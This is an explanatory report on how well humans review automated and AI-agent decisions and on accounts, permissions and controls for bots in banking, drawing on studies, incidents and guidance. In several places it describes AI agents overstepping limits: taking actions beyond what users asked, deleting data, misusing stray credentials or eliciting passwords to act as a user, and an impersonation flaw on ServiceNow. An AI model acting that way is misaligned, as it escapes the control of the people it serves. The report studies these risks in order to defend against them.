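It is less clear how common automation bias is among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task like their normal work. This suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

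A more recent experiment found a stronger effect than the Commission's. HRD's trade magazine article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on 528 people in the United States who screened equally qualified applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. They followed moderately biased recommendations in either direction, and when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Biased recommendations changed people's choices in both experiments, but the Commission's participants followed them less closely, perhaps because they were professionals with settled preferences.

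### Missing information, volume and rare errors

Some reviewers approve a bad request because the screen hides what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions on actions that an AI agent proposed in simulated office work. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. When the agent then asks to send a file, the recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices.

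Each volunteer used one of four screens and saw six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
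| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only reorganised them, saved time, but its effect on harmful approvals might be due to chance, since the researchers' 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. This is a reason for the loan bank to improve the approval screen before spending anything on training reviewers.

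The volume of reviews is another cause of missed errors. The evidence comes mostly from software developers, whose coding agents ask for permission many times a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they have come to trust it.

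The AI company Anthropic ran the largest test and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with the text of a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

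Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automated check to replace the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not risking their own code, so they may have cared less than they would at work. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to attribute to the setting, which was the same for everyone. It fits Anthropic's data on real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they evidently do pay attention when a question seems important.

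Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. Others first wrote rules about spending, sending, deleting and private data, so they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they let through 60%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the checking was already done, although Yan did not test that explanation.

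Rare errors are a further problem, and a better AI can make it worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) uses a formal model to predict that people put in less effort as the AI improves, because their own attention matters less often. A person working with a very good algorithm can then do worse than one working with a mediocre algorithm. Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés, and those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately.

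Three of these studies, all simulations, measured something close to the loan bank's d, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision.

| Study | Reviewers | How common the bad items were | Bad items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

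The reviewers stopped the fewest bad items where those items were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the reason, but a bank should be wary of using a figure from an experiment in which half the cases were bad. At the loan bank, about one in eleven of the cases sent to reviewers is wrong, compared with about one in 140 in the random sample of the rest.

### Loan officers in working firms

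The best evidence on time pressure and incentives comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 18,500 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms.

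The officers added less to profit at the busiest hours and on the working days around national holidays. They also added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They added more when their notes recorded information the AI did not have, such as a relative's willingness to help with payments or the reason for an old lawsuit. In July 2024, the company began to include loan quality in the officers' evaluations. After that, poor incentives reduced the officers' contribution to profit less than before, while fatigue reduced it more.

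In the paper's detailed results, the officers made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, less than the estimated 13,377 on the AI's terms, although the introduction describes their average contribution as positive. They did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but a small number of very bad decisions pulled their average down. The AI had advised refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, so the officers were not simply following its advice. The sample contains only approved loans, so these figures do not count the losses the officers avoided by refusing bad ones.

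Incentives can also affect what reviewers choose to look at. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants were more likely to override the AI when the explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that pays reviewers for throughput or repayment may discourage them from looking at information that could reveal an error.

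Review helped at another lender, in a field experiment that Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake, and evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation did not disagree much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to disagree on, mainly ones in which those factors seemed to conflict. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

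In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators did best when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. In 2019, Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders that relied on a machine-generated credit score for trade credit. Half of the lenders got more freedom to depart from the score, and according to Chen and colleagues, their credit risk fell by more on average.

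Human judgement is not always better than a model's. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, randomly assigned car-loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, though the two performed about the same on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment did not test human review of the algorithm's decisions, but it suggests that a loan officer who simply repeats the model's work from the same data is unlikely to improve on it.

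Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that how the bank presents a score also matters. In their online experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors judged simplified versions of real applications. Those who saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They were also about 7% faster. The participants had no relevant information that the AI lacked, so they gained by following it more consistently. A signal like that would not have helped anyone at the loan bank spot the misread payslip, and might have made them less likely to spot it.

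*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. Either method would suit step 2, because reading one number from a payslip takes seconds.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off a batch of denials at once.

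ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, the same time the loan bank spends on 1,500 applications. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters they did not open the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so it never stopped a patient from receiving care. That timing bears on how much harm the denials did, though patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna did not explain in its reply what a doctor contributes to a review that takes 1.2 seconds.

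Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank's reviewers had more time and a stricter procedure. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing the company's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but by mistake it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, nearly the whole outstanding principal.

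According to the February 2021 judgment of the federal district court in New York, Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily make the interest payment that staff wanted. They had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. This required setting three fields, "principal", "fund" and "front", to the internal account, but a contractor in India set only "principal".

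Citibank required three people to approve a payment of this size. The contractor's supervisor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that setting the "principal" field was enough. Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning did not state the amount or mention principal. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would have looked normal.

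Staff found the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022.

If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of catching an error, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they all read the same screen with the same wrong idea of what the fields do, their chances of missing it are not independent, and the second and third approvals may add almost nothing. A single line showing the total about to leave the bank, roughly $900 million, would probably have helped more than another approver.

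### Planting errors to measure d

A firm can directly measure how often its reviewers catch errors by seeding, or planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones. The loan bank could take payslips whose income its staff have already confirmed, change the reading (for example, from 2,400 to 4,200), run steps 3 and 4, and put the applications in the reviewers' queue. A block after the checkpoint has to stop every seeded case before the bot in step 5 enters an imaginary loan. The reviewers should know that the bank does this, but not which cases it has planted.

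Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The estimate of d is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Its standard error is √(d × (1 − d) ÷ n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. The loan bank's reviewers could therefore be correcting anywhere from about 64 to 104 of the 140 errors that reach them each month. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 seeded errors.

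Fifty cases are still enough to reveal a serious problem. If reviewers caught only 15 of them, the interval would run from about 17% to 43%. The next table shows how lower values of d change the example, with the cost still £400 per error and £4,500 a month for review.

| d | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Loss avoided minus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84 | 116 | £29,100 |
| 30% | 42 | 158 | £12,300 |
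| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 19 | 181 | £3,100 |

At d = 30%, reviewers miss 98 of the errors in the cases they review, and another 60 errors are in cases they never see. The checkpoint still saves more than it costs, and would until d fell to about 8%. But the bank loses more than half of the benefit, and ordinary reports would not show this loss because the reviewers still handle 1,500 cases in 100 hours.

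Fifty seeded errors are far too few to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer sees ten of them and catches six, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A swapped digit is easy to see beside the payslip, but a month that includes a one-off bonus is not, and a bank that plants only the easy kind will overestimate d. Planting many errors also makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. That helps in practice, but it means the result holds only while the seeding continues.

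The bank should also check how often reviewers overturn sound decisions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the fullest screen refused 14% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for people with the barest one. If the loan bank's reviewers behaved the same way, moving from the barest screen to the fullest would correct about 43 more errors a month, worth £17,200, but overturn about 80 more sound decisions. The change would still be worthwhile at the £100 assumed earlier for each of those decisions, but not if each wrongly declined applicant cost the bank £300.

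### Blind second review

Seeding errors measures how often reviewers catch the kinds of errors the bank has thought of. For other kinds, a second person can review some of the same cases without seeing the first person's answer, and a senior colleague can settle any disagreement.

Suppose the bank does this for 300 of the 1,500 cases. The first reviewers find 17 real errors and the second reviewers find 20, including 12 that the first reviewers also found. The first reviewers' d is therefore about 60% (12 of 20). If their 17 errors are 60% of the total, there were about 28 errors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

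This method assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, an assumption that failed at Citibank. If the screen both reviewers used hid ten more errors, the true total would be 38 and the first reviewers' d would be only 45%. The second review should therefore use a different source where possible, such as the original payslip or a call to the employer.

### Override rates and time per case

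Firms usually track the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the proposed decision, because the software records it anyway. Let e be the share of reviewed cases that are wrong and f the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The override rate is then

e × d + (1 − e) × f.

A low override rate alone does not show how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer never overturns a sound decision, so that f is zero, an override rate of 1% could mean that 1.25% of cases are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of them, or that 10% are wrong and the reviewer catches 10% of them.

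An override rate that looks healthy can also mislead. Reviewers could match the 5.6% that the loan bank expects by overturning 84 sound decisions and catching no errors. The Chinese loan officers changed the AI's advice very often, and on average the lender earned slightly less as a result.

The override rate becomes useful once the bank knows e from blind second review or d from seeding. It is also an early warning that is easy to track. If it falls suddenly in a month when neither the payslip reader nor the mix of applicants has changed, the cause is probably a change in the reviewers.

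Time per case can show that no review took place, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but it can never show that a review was good. A reviewer who takes four minutes may have spent three of them on the phone, and in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best screen were quicker than those who had to read the full log. The bank should therefore compare times only between reviewers who use the same screen for similar cases, and look at the shortest times instead of the average. If reviewers need at least 20 seconds to open a payslip and compare two numbers, the share of approvals faster than that is a fair measure of how many cases nobody checked. Blocking the approve button for 20 seconds would spoil the measure, because reviewers could wait without checking anything.

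## The accounts and permissions automations run under

The loan bank can time a reviewer's decisions, or notice that one reviewer never reverses a decline, only if it knows who made each decision. It relies on logins for this, but the lending system records which account made an entry, not whether the account's owner, a colleague or a bot was using it.

An account's credentials, such as a password or a digital certificate, prove the right to use it, and its permissions limit what it can do. One bot may depend on several accounts. According to Microsoft's *Set a run owner on a desktop flow connection*, Power Automate checks the permissions of one identity, the "run owner", and uses a Windows account to open the session. The loan bot then logs in to the lending system with a third account, the only one of the three that appears in that system's records.

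### What the lending system records

The bank could give the bot an employee's own login, which is correct for an attended bot. UiPath advises running attended bots under the user's account, with credentials the user knows and provides, so that the bot can't do anything the user couldn't. The employee watches the bot and is responsible for the entry as if they had typed it.

For the unattended bot in step 5, the same choice produces a false record. The lending system would show the analyst entering 10,000 results a month, many of them at night. An entry the analyst made by hand, such as a loan for a relative, would look like all the others. The analyst could claim the bot made it, and the bank could blame the analyst for the bot's mistakes. The record would lack what security specialists call non-repudiation, meaning that whoever performed an action cannot credibly deny it.

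If five workflows log in to a lending system with one shared machine account, the system's records show that software made an entry, but not which workflow. People may know the password too. Dsouza and Lotorto (2026), in *Service Principals in Microsoft Power Platform*, warn Microsoft's customers about automations that depend on a password known to three employees. Any of the three could log in and make an entry that looks like an automation's.

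A separate machine account for each bot ties every entry to one script. If the bot also types the run's reference number into a notes field, an investigator can trace the loan to the run, but not to a person. UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide* recommends machine accounts for unattended processes "that should not be the responsibility of any particular user". That is sensible for the login, but someone must be accountable for what the account does, so the bank should register an owner for each account, normally the process owner.

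On a low-code platform, the bank's automations may run under the builder's login without anyone having decided that they should. When a builder first adds a step that uses, say, a SharePoint list, the platform asks them to sign in and saves that sign-in as a connection. Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow* explains that everyone who uses a flow uses the connections embedded in it, so the target system attributes each action to the builder, whoever triggered the run. In a customer request to Microsoft titled *Power Automate*, ReggieM_BCBS (2022) complained that SharePoint named the flow's owner as the person who had modified a file, and that emails went out in the owner's name.

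Microsoft lets a builder require each person who starts a flow manually to use their own connection, so the target system records that person. This would not help with the small loans, because the applicant triggers the run and has no account in the bank's systems.

A co-owner of a shared flow cannot change the credentials behind the builder's connection but can edit the flow to add a block that uses that connection. A colleague could then email a customer from the analyst's mailbox. A builder can also make a SharePoint list a co-owner, which lets everyone who can edit the list edit the flow.

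Microsoft did not allow people to share the connections that run desktop flows, because the recipient could have acted in the owner's name. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would allow limited sharing from 30 June. The run owner has to be a machine account, and only other machine accounts can receive the connection.

| Login the bot uses | Actor on record | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
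| An employee's own | The employee | Whether the employee or the bot made the entry |
| Shared machine account | The account | Which workflow acted, or which person who knows the password |
| Machine account for one bot | That bot | Who answers for it, unless the bank has registered an owner |
| Builder's shared connection | The builder | Who triggered the run and who last edited the flow |

In the EU, a bank would struggle to justify the shared account. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025, and Regulation 2024/1774 sets out its details. The regulation requires firms to identify uniquely the people and systems that access their information, limit generic and shared accounts as far as possible, and be able to tell at all times which user performed an action. It requires a separate account for each member of staff but does not expressly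 require one for each bot. Still, it is hard to see how a bank could identify five workflows uniquely if they all log in under the same name.

The better choice is not always available. Microsoft's machine accounts, called service principals, cannot use the standard connectors for SharePoint, Outlook or Teams, which require a user's identity. Dsouza and Lotorto suggest a compromise in which a service principal owns the flow and a closely restricted service account handles those connectors. They put the licence for such a flow at about $150 a month. That is much less than the £4,500 a month the loan bank spends on reviews, but it would add up for a firm with hundreds of minor workflows.

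### Separation of duties when software does both jobs

Separation of duties means that no single person or account may both initiate and approve the same transaction. For example, a lending system might block the account that entered a loan from releasing the money, a step a payments clerk normally performs.

A bank can undo this control by accident. For example, a manager might ask for the bot to release small loans as well, to save the clerk's time. The lending system blocks this, so the builder gives the script a second login for the release. The check now passes because the account names differ, but the script, and anyone who can edit it, controls both accounts.

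UiPath describes a similar weakness in an attended bot that both submits and approves expense reports. The employee could pause the bot just after it logged in with approval rights and approve any report by hand. UiPath suggests having the attended bot submit reports and a separate unattended bot approve those that meet a rule, such as a limit on the amount. That works as long as the employees who submit reports cannot change the limit.

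Giving the loan bot its own account can also remove a safeguard. While the bot used the analyst's login, the lending system would have stopped the analyst from approving a loan the bot had entered. Once the bot has its own account, the analyst could change the script to enter a loan for an invented borrower and then approve it, if the analyst is on the list of reviewers. The builder often fills in that list. The bank therefore has to keep the builder from reviewing the workflow's cases and have someone else approve changes to the script.

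Khuperkar, who runs a company that sells AI systems, proposes in *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments* that banks extend their usual arrangement to AI agents. The agent would propose each action, and a named person would approve it before it reached a customer or a core system. Auditors would recognise the pattern, but at the loan bank a person would have to check all 10,000 results, which would cost about £30,000 a month.

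The bank could use a second piece of software as the checker, but this separates duties only if different people build and control that software, it runs under a different account, and it uses some information that the first workflow did not produce. A release bot that reads the income from the lending system will find 4,200 and pay out the loan. Separation of duties protects a bank mainly against dishonest staff and stolen logins.

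### Testing for conflicts

The bank first needs a list of permissions that nobody should hold together. For the small loans, the list would include entering a loan and releasing its funds, editing the workflow and reviewing its cases, and changing a customer's bank details and paying that customer. It can then test for conflicts in four steps:

1. For each account, list the permissions that the target system actually grants, and look for forbidden pairs.
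2. For each person, add up their own permissions and those of every account they can control, whether because they know the password, can reset it, or can edit a workflow that uses it. Look for forbidden pairs again.
3. Search past transactions for any in which the same account or person did both halves.
4. In a test copy of the lending system, make the bot attempt a forbidden action and confirm that the system refuses.

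The second step finds conflicts that reviewing each workflow separately would miss. Suppose a colleague in payments has built a workflow that refunds overpaid instalments. It needs permission to release payments, while the analyst's workflow needs permission to enter loans. Neither needs both, so each looks harmless by itself. If they share a machine account, that account can do both, and so can the analyst and the colleague, even if their own logins allow neither.

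Separate accounts may not be enough, as the next table shows.

| Arrangement | One account can enter and release | One person can enter and release |
|---|---|---|
| Both workflows share an account | Yes | Yes, either builder |
| Separate accounts, but the analyst co-owns both workflows | No | Yes, the analyst |
| Separate accounts and separate owners | No | No, except platform administrators |

The work of checking for conflicts grows quickly when workflows share accounts. Ten workflows on one account make 45 pairs that might conflict, and an eleventh adds ten more. If each workflow has its own account, the bank can skip comparing accounts and concentrate on people.

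Administrators are the hardest users to restrict. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* shows how an administrator can make any user a co-owner of a flow. Administrators need this power, but one could use it to take control of both workflows. The bank can at least alert someone outside the administrators' team whenever an administrator uses it.

Old sharing arrangements are also worth reviewing. Until June 2025, a Power Automate user could make someone co-owner of a flow even if that person did not belong to its environment, the container in which a firm keeps a group of apps and flows. Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that people outside the environment would get an error message from then on.

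Under DORA, firms must update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Microsoft suggests checking the owners of flows monthly or quarterly. The loan workflow handles 60,000 applications in six months, so the bank should run the search of past transactions daily, which takes a single database query once it is written.

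### Passwords, narrow permissions and departing builders

A credential vault is a program that stores passwords and keys in encrypted form, releases them to authorised software, and records each release. UiPath's orchestrator can fetch a bot's login from several commercial vaults, including CyberArk's and HashiCorp's. An administrator enters the credentials, and the analyst building the bot refers to them by name without needing to see the password for the lending system.

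The alternative is often a password inside the script or in a file beside it. Fisher and Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list configuration files and logs among the places where keys are left unprotected. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, they explain that a simple API key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it, often with access to everything the API offers. They recommend credentials that expire quickly and work only for a narrow purpose.

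A vault keeps the password secret, but it does not control what the script does after logging in. Anyone who can edit the script can use the account without seeing the password. The account's permissions therefore limit the damage far more than the vault does.

Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the permissions its task requires. The bot in step 5 needs to open an application and enter a result, but it doesn't need to release funds, change a customer's bank details, or create users. Old lending systems may offer only a few broad roles, so the narrowest one that can enter a loan may also let the bot edit addresses. In that case, the bank could restrict the account to one machine and stop the bot if the day's total exceeds an expected amount.

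These choices matter when the employee who built a flow leaves. According to Microsoft, a shared flow continues to run if it still has an active owner, but blocks that use the departed employee's connections may fail. A flow with no other owner is an orphan. An administrator can find orphans by looking for flows without a listed owner or by running a script that compares every flow's owners with the staff directory.

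If the bank kept the analyst's account open so that loans could continue, it would break the EU's DORA regulation, which requires firms to withdraw access without undue delay when employment ends. The lending system would also attribute new loans to someone who no longer works there. A move inside the bank can be worse because nothing fails. If the analyst transfers to payments and gains the right to release funds, the old connection and the new permission together create a conflict, even though nobody has changed the workflow.

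For important flows, Microsoft's *Support for service principal owned flows* recommends making a machine account the owner. The flow's connections then have to be shared with that account. A hurried administrator may not realise that changing the flow's owner does not replace the analyst's connections. Unless the administrator also replaces each connection, the target systems may go on recording actions under the analyst's name. Dsouza and Lotorto note that machine accounts avoid the usual 90-day expiry of connections, but that their secret or certificate expires after 24 months at most. The flow presumably stops if nobody renews it.

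### Agents that choose their own tools

An administrator can read a fixed script and work out which permissions it needs, but cannot do the same for an agent, so the easy solution is to give the agent every permission it might need. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad access may take unexpected routes to its goal, such as deleting a whole dataset, and may use stray credentials it finds.

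If the loan bank replaced its workflow with an agent, the agent might need to read payslips, query credit data and enter results. It would need each permission for only part of a run, and only for one applicant. The bank could issue a token for each task, which is a temporary pass that specifies the loan application and the permitted actions and expires within minutes. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing a password, already supports such tokens. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the bank specify more exact terms, such as a single loan and a maximum amount.

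Agents often act for a particular person. A loan officer may ask one to prepare a referred application, for example. The safest rule is that the agent may do only what the officer, the agent's own account and the task all allow:

agent's permissions in the run = officer's permissions ∩ agent's account permissions ∩ task's permissions.

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". If the officer may approve loans up to £5,000, the agent's account may read and draft, and the task covers one application, then the agent may only read and draft, and only for that application. The lending system should record the agent as the actor and the officer as the person it acted for. If the agent uses the officer's login, as many do, the record has the same fault as that of the bot running under the analyst's name.

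The rule leaves open some questions raised in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One is how a firm should treat information that an agent has combined. For example, an officer might be entitled to see an applicant's repayments and the names of local employers with late payrolls, but not a list of the applicants likely to lose their jobs. Others are how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it.

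NIST has put these questions out for consultation but has not yet published answers that a bank could follow. The comment period on the paper closed on 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre plans a practical guide with a worked example, limited at first to agents inside a firm and excluding outside agents, such as one that a customer sends to apply for a loan.

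Until then, Fisher and Galluzzo want firms to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. The FSB also suggested individual identifiers in its June 2026 draft. It adds that when an agent passes parts of its task to sub-agents, each sub-agent should get only the permissions for its part. The FSB also mentions dynamic access management, in which software grants and withdraws permissions during the run, and advises watching for agents that query databases they do not need.

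Asking a person to approve each new permission would add to the prompts that people already approve by reflex. Fisher and Galluzzo also describe how an agent that can question the user mid-task could ask for a password and then log in as that person. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns developers not to use such questions to request sensitive information.

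An agent with two permissions that separation of duties should keep apart is riskier than a script with both, because nobody can check beforehand that the agent will not combine them. The bank could let the agent enter loans and have a different account, which the agent cannot reach, release them. It could also give the agent both permissions and have the lending system block it from releasing any loan it entered. Separate accounts are safer because they do not depend on the lending system correctly tracking which loans the agent entered.

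### Access failures on low-code platforms

In August 2021, the security company UpGuard reported the best-known failure, in which 47 organisations had exposed about 38 million records through websites built with Microsoft Power Apps portals. No stolen password was involved. The organisations included American Airlines, Ford, several American public bodies and Microsoft. The records included names, job applicants' social security numbers, and data on Covid-19 vaccination appointments.

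A portal could publish a list of records as a data feed for other programs to read. Anyone on the internet could read the feed unless the builder also switched on a separate permission setting, which was off by default. Microsoft had documented this and at first told UpGuard that the product was working as designed. That was true in one sense, but 47 organisations had made the same mistake, which suggests that the default was at least as much to blame as the builders. Microsoft later switched the permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool that let customers check existing ones.

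In February 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the product, which it had by then renamed Power Pages. The flaw was in the platform's own code, so builders could not have prevented it by choosing the right settings. It could let an outsider bypass the controls on user registration and gain unauthorized access, and attackers had already used it. Microsoft fixed the service centrally, told the affected customers, and explained how to look for signs of misuse.

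In January 2026, the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw affecting AI agents on ServiceNow, a platform many large firms use to run internal workflows. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and have an agent act with the employee's permissions. The platform had used the same secret for every customer and accepted the email address as sufficient proof of identity. ServiceNow had fixed most of the systems it hosts by the end of October 2025. It replaced the shared secret, withdrew the agent AppOmni had used in its demonstration, and knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. In such an attack, the records would have named the employee as the actor, and the damage would have depended on what the employee's account was allowed to do.

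## Releasing, changing and stopping an automation

Even a bot with its own login and the narrowest possible permissions can enter thousands of wrong results if someone releases a faulty script or the screen it works on changes. People's decisions throughout the automation's life determine whether the bank prevents such errors, or at least notices them quickly. For the small-loan workflow, those decisions might look like this.

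| Stage | What a person decides | Evidence the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The process owner accepts the workflow as theirs | Purpose, owner, version, accounts and connected systems |
| Risk rating | A risk officer decides how much harm a failure could do | The rating and the reasons for it |
| Testing | A tester decides whether the results are good enough | Test cases with expected and actual results |
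| Approval | Someone other than the builder decides whether it may go live | Name, date and the exact version |
| Release | An operator confirms that the approved version runs on every machine | Installation log and a comparison of versions |
| Monitoring | Operations staff decide which alerts need action | Daily counts, alerts and responses |
| Change | The approver decides how much to test again | Change request, reason and new test results |
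| Halt | An authorised person stops the workflow and later restarts it | Times, reasons and a list of affected cases |
| Retirement | The process owner decides that nobody needs it any more | Date, closed accounts and an archived copy of the script |

### Inventory and risk rating

A bank cannot test or stop an automation that it does not know it has. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024) wrote *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* for COSO, the private body behind the internal control framework that most American listed companies use. The paper sets out fourteen controls for bots, based on a study in which Eulerich, Wood and two other researchers interviewed auditors, IT specialists and others who work with RPA. Many organisations had trouble with security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of bots, and staff no longer knowing how a process works. The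 researchers then asked professionals for feedback on the controls. This suggests that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has shown that firms that follow it have fewer failures.

The first two controls check whether existing software or an existing bot could already do the job. Another calls for the firm to keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots and regularly compare it with the bots actually running. The loan bank could compare its inventory with the orchestrator's schedules and with the machine accounts that log in to the lending system. An account that logs in every night but belongs to no listed bot deserves immediate attention. An inventory of unattended bots alone is too narrow for a low-code platform, where a flow may run under its builder's own connection without any bot. The EU's DORA regulation has a broader requirement that financial firms keep inventories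 of their information and technology assets and update them after every major change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the most explicit official advice on risk rating in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which names bots and automated workflows among the tools it covers. The guidance applies to medical device makers, not drug makers. It is not binding, but device makers are legally required to validate such software. The FDA treats a software function as a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. A risk can be foreseeable without being probable, so a manufacturer should still consider a power cut even if one is unlikely in any given week.

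The FDA illustrates the rating with software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the FDA considers an intermediate rating reasonable, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. If the software also checks them, the rating is high.

Reviewers missed many errors in the experiments on human review, so a firm that lowers an automation's risk rating because a person checks its output ought to measure how often that person catches errors. Otherwise, the firm may reduce testing by more than the review justifies.

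The FDA lets a manufacturer rate each function's risk separately, but the rating depends on the eventual harm a failure could cause. If a bank used the same test with unaffordable loans in place of unsafe devices, it would rate the payslip reader as high risk, even when rated separately.

### Testing and approval

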